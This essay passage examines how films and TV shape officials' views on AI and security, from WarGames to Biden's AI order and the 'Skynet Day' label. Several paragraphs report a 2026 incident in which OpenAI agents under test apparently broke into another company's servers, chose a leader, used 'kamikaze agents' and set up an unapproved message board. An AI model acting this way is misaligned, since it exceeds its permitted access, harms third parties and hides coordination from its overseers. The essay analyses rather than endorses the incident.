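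Other circumstances have the opposite effect. Presidents have little time to read, and a film holds their attention longer than almost any briefing. *Dead Reckoning* runs for 163 minutes, more than twice as long as the 70-minute meeting at which Biden and his aides went through the finished order. Biden watched the film once and spent more time in briefings overall, but few of them can have had his undivided attention for that long.

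Fiction can also have an influence where there is no real precedent. Everything Reed listed as having alarmed Biden came from software under its user's control, and in 2023 there was no dramatic real example of AI escaping control to show him. If the film gave Biden a new picture, it was probably of that happening. His advisers may well have described the danger, but the film would have been where he first saw it happen to people. At the signing, though, he talked about being impersonated, so the film doesn't seem to have replaced his earlier worry.

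The strongest reason to expect a larger effect is a president's power. An ordinary viewer made slightly more anxious by a film may only talk about it, but a slightly anxious president can ask a question that people with security clearances spend weeks answering, as Vessey did after Reagan saw *WarGames*. An average effect that is tiny in an experiment can therefore still matter when the person affected can order a review.

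But that power mattered only if Biden used it, and there is no report that he asked anyone about the film. Work on the order was probably already under way, so there was also little left for him to start. He could still have asked for faster work or a stricter passage on loss of control, and I would look for an effect there if the drafts were ever released.

Experiments measure the average reaction of hundreds of people, which may not match how one president reacts. Reagan had been an actor, retold film plots to Congress and recommended a thriller to a prime minister, so he was probably more susceptible to fiction than most people. Using him to predict Biden's reaction would be a mistake even if every story about him were true.

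### From killer robots to "Skynet Day"

A story can also give officials a way to discuss an issue, whether or not it changes anyone's mind. Valerie Hudson, a foreign policy scholar who took part in the 2019 symposium, once watched senior government analysts argue passionately for half an hour about which Marvel superhero best represented the United States. They chose Iron Man over Captain America and the Hulk. In her contribution, she argues that a story can help persuade colleagues only if most of them already know it. In 2003 the Pentagon had to hold a special screening of *The Battle of Algiers*, a 1966 film about an insurgency, because so few officers had seen it.

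Everyone in the debate over autonomous weapons knew *The Terminator*. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against these weapons and observed their events. Most earlier writing on popular culture and world politics had interpreted the stories themselves, but she wanted to see what people involved in making policy did with them. She was interested in what scholars call constitutive effects, in which a story helps define a problem rather than pushing opinion for or against a policy.

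Campaigners and journalists both used science fiction. In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries met at the United Nations to discuss autonomous weapons. Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor* describes how science fiction references filled the coverage, and a Wall Street Journal blog headlined its report "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations." A week before the meeting, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots." She had also written approvingly about that year's remake of *RoboCop*.

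Carpenter doubts that any of this created the public's fear. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) she noted that Hollywood's lethal robots vary widely and often aren't rebels, so the films alone can't explain why the robot uprising became the standard image. She suspected that people were already uneasy about machines killing people and chose an image that fitted. Her finding that the phrase "killer robots" didn't change public opinion supports this view, although the phrase did seem to affect media coverage. She concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it."

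Senior officers adopted the vocabulary too. In 2016 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum," his term for the problem of machines that can make life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on rules for them. Kellman and Bahr (2026) cite the phrase as an example of how US officials use *The Terminator* to frame the ethics of military AI. Their Associated Press article, *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, is mainly about a newer nickname for July 22, 2026, when news of the Hugging Face breach was spreading. "Skynet" is the military network that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films.

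Kellman and Bahr also mention *Aliens*, *Jurassic Park*, *2001*, *The Matrix*, *Ex Machina*, *Minority Report*, *Blade Runner* and *A House of Dynamite*. They don't mention *Mission: Impossible*, even though the Entity breaks into networks and Skynet is best known for sending assassins through time. Three years after the headlines about Biden, reporters still couldn't expect readers to recognize the Entity. By Hudson's standard, an official who wanted to alarm a colleague in 2023 would have done better to mention Skynet.

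### Whether a label changes decisions

Selva's phrase came after the policy. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous weapons that required commanders and operators to keep appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. In 2017 Selva told a Senate committee that he favored keeping people in charge of decisions to kill. His *Terminator* reference made an existing position easier to explain to people who would not read the directive.

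The nickname "Skynet Day" came after the event it describes, so the event itself is more likely than the name to have influenced officials. Without the nickname, OpenAI's agents would still have broken into another company's servers, and California would still have had something to sue over. Showing that the label changed a decision would require evidence that officials given the same facts under a different name chose differently. Carpenter's test of the phrase "killer robots" comes closest, but nobody seems to have repeated it with officials.

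A label could still affect which options people take seriously. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared manifestos from three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on harms to marginalized communities. They argue that each camp's story makes some policies look natural and others pointless. People who expect an apocalypse favor central control, Andreessen's side rejects regulation, and some critics of present-day AI come to see reform as futile.

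In his manifesto, published two weeks before Biden signed the order, Andreessen associates caution about technology with Frankenstein and the Terminator to make the caution look irrational. An official who talks about Skynet may therefore make one listener more worried and convince another that the worry is childish.

The study shows what each story leaves out, but not whether governments leave out the same things, because none of the three texts Oldenburg and Papyshev analyzed came from a government. They cite one study that found that official AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. Another examined 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act and found many competing pictures of the technology, which suggests that lawmakers hear several stories at once. Biden's order is a counterexample to the narrowing they fear. It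 covered both discrimination in hiring and AI that evades control, so if the film favored one camp's story, the order still included the other camp's concerns.

### Whether the influence does harm

The journalist Eoin Higgins thinks dramatic stories about AI do damage. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), he argues that talk of rogue agents hid OpenAI's more ordinary failure to properly restrict the agents it was testing. His examples include Representative Ted Lieu, who wrote that the agents "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack." Higgins fears that legislators who picture a machine uprising will accept the companies' own account of how powerful their products are and react with panic instead of measured rules.

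Part of this is persuasive. As Higgins notes, METR's investigation didn't assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so the public knows more about the agents' behavior than about the company's mistakes. Portraying the AI as a villain with its own will conveniently distracts from whoever failed to secure the system.

However, his two explanations are compatible. A company can restrict its agents badly, and the agents can also go "rogue", which need only mean doing things nobody wanted. Their unapproved message board is an example. He also mostly blames OpenAI staff, researchers and commentators who were interpreting a real event, rather than films. Lieu would have had the same alarming chat logs even if James Cameron had never made a film.

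Fiction did more direct damage in another case raised in the symposium. Hudson was chilled by Daniel and Musgrave's account of *24*, a television series in which torture regularly produces the information that prevents disaster. The series gave American military interrogators the false idea that torture works, and they acted on it. Its influence was so strong that officials asked the producers, without success, to show torture failing.

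Defenders of fiction's influence can reply that Reagan took a question from *WarGames* and got the answer from a general. On this view, a film does little harm if an expert then answers the question it raises, and it can do some good if nobody had thought to ask. Computer security had been a specialist's concern for sixteen years before the president raised it. A story can also get people discussing a danger before it has any victims, which is useful when the first occurrence might be very bad. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment found that apocalyptic headlines didn't reduce worry about AI's present harms, which also weakens the fear that attention to one danger crowds out attention to another, at least among the public.

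Critics can reasonably reply that officials sometimes go beyond asking questions, as Quayle did when he treated an invented war as evidence in favor of a weapon. A president also has less attention to spare than a survey respondent, so a danger the public can worry about with little effort may take up a week of White House staff time. Films also favor dangers that have villains. Biased software that rejects job applicants, which Biden's order covers, would be a less likely subject.

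That bias would matter most if officials had no other source of information about AI, but Biden had several in 2023. The argument that the film made a neglected danger easier to imagine is also weak in his case, because researchers had already raised loss of control with his advisers. For a leader who had received no briefings, the risk of learning something false from a film would be much greater, and a good question raised by the film would be much more valuable.

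Daniel and Musgrave suggest that scholars of international relations should advise filmmakers, as scientists already do. Brennan thinks that if officials absorb stories this easily, that is a reason to be cautious about using stories. Governments have long used them, and she cites a count of more than 800 feature films that the US Defense Department supported between 1911 and 2017.

Some former commanders now write fiction about war. Jacobsen's *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* reviews three recent novels about a war between the United States and China, one co-written by a retired American admiral and another written by a retired Australian general. These writers know far more about war than most screenwriters, so their novels may mislead officials less. But they also have opinions about what governments should buy and whom they should fear, and a reader absorbed in the plot is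 less likely to question those opinions than the same advice in a memo.
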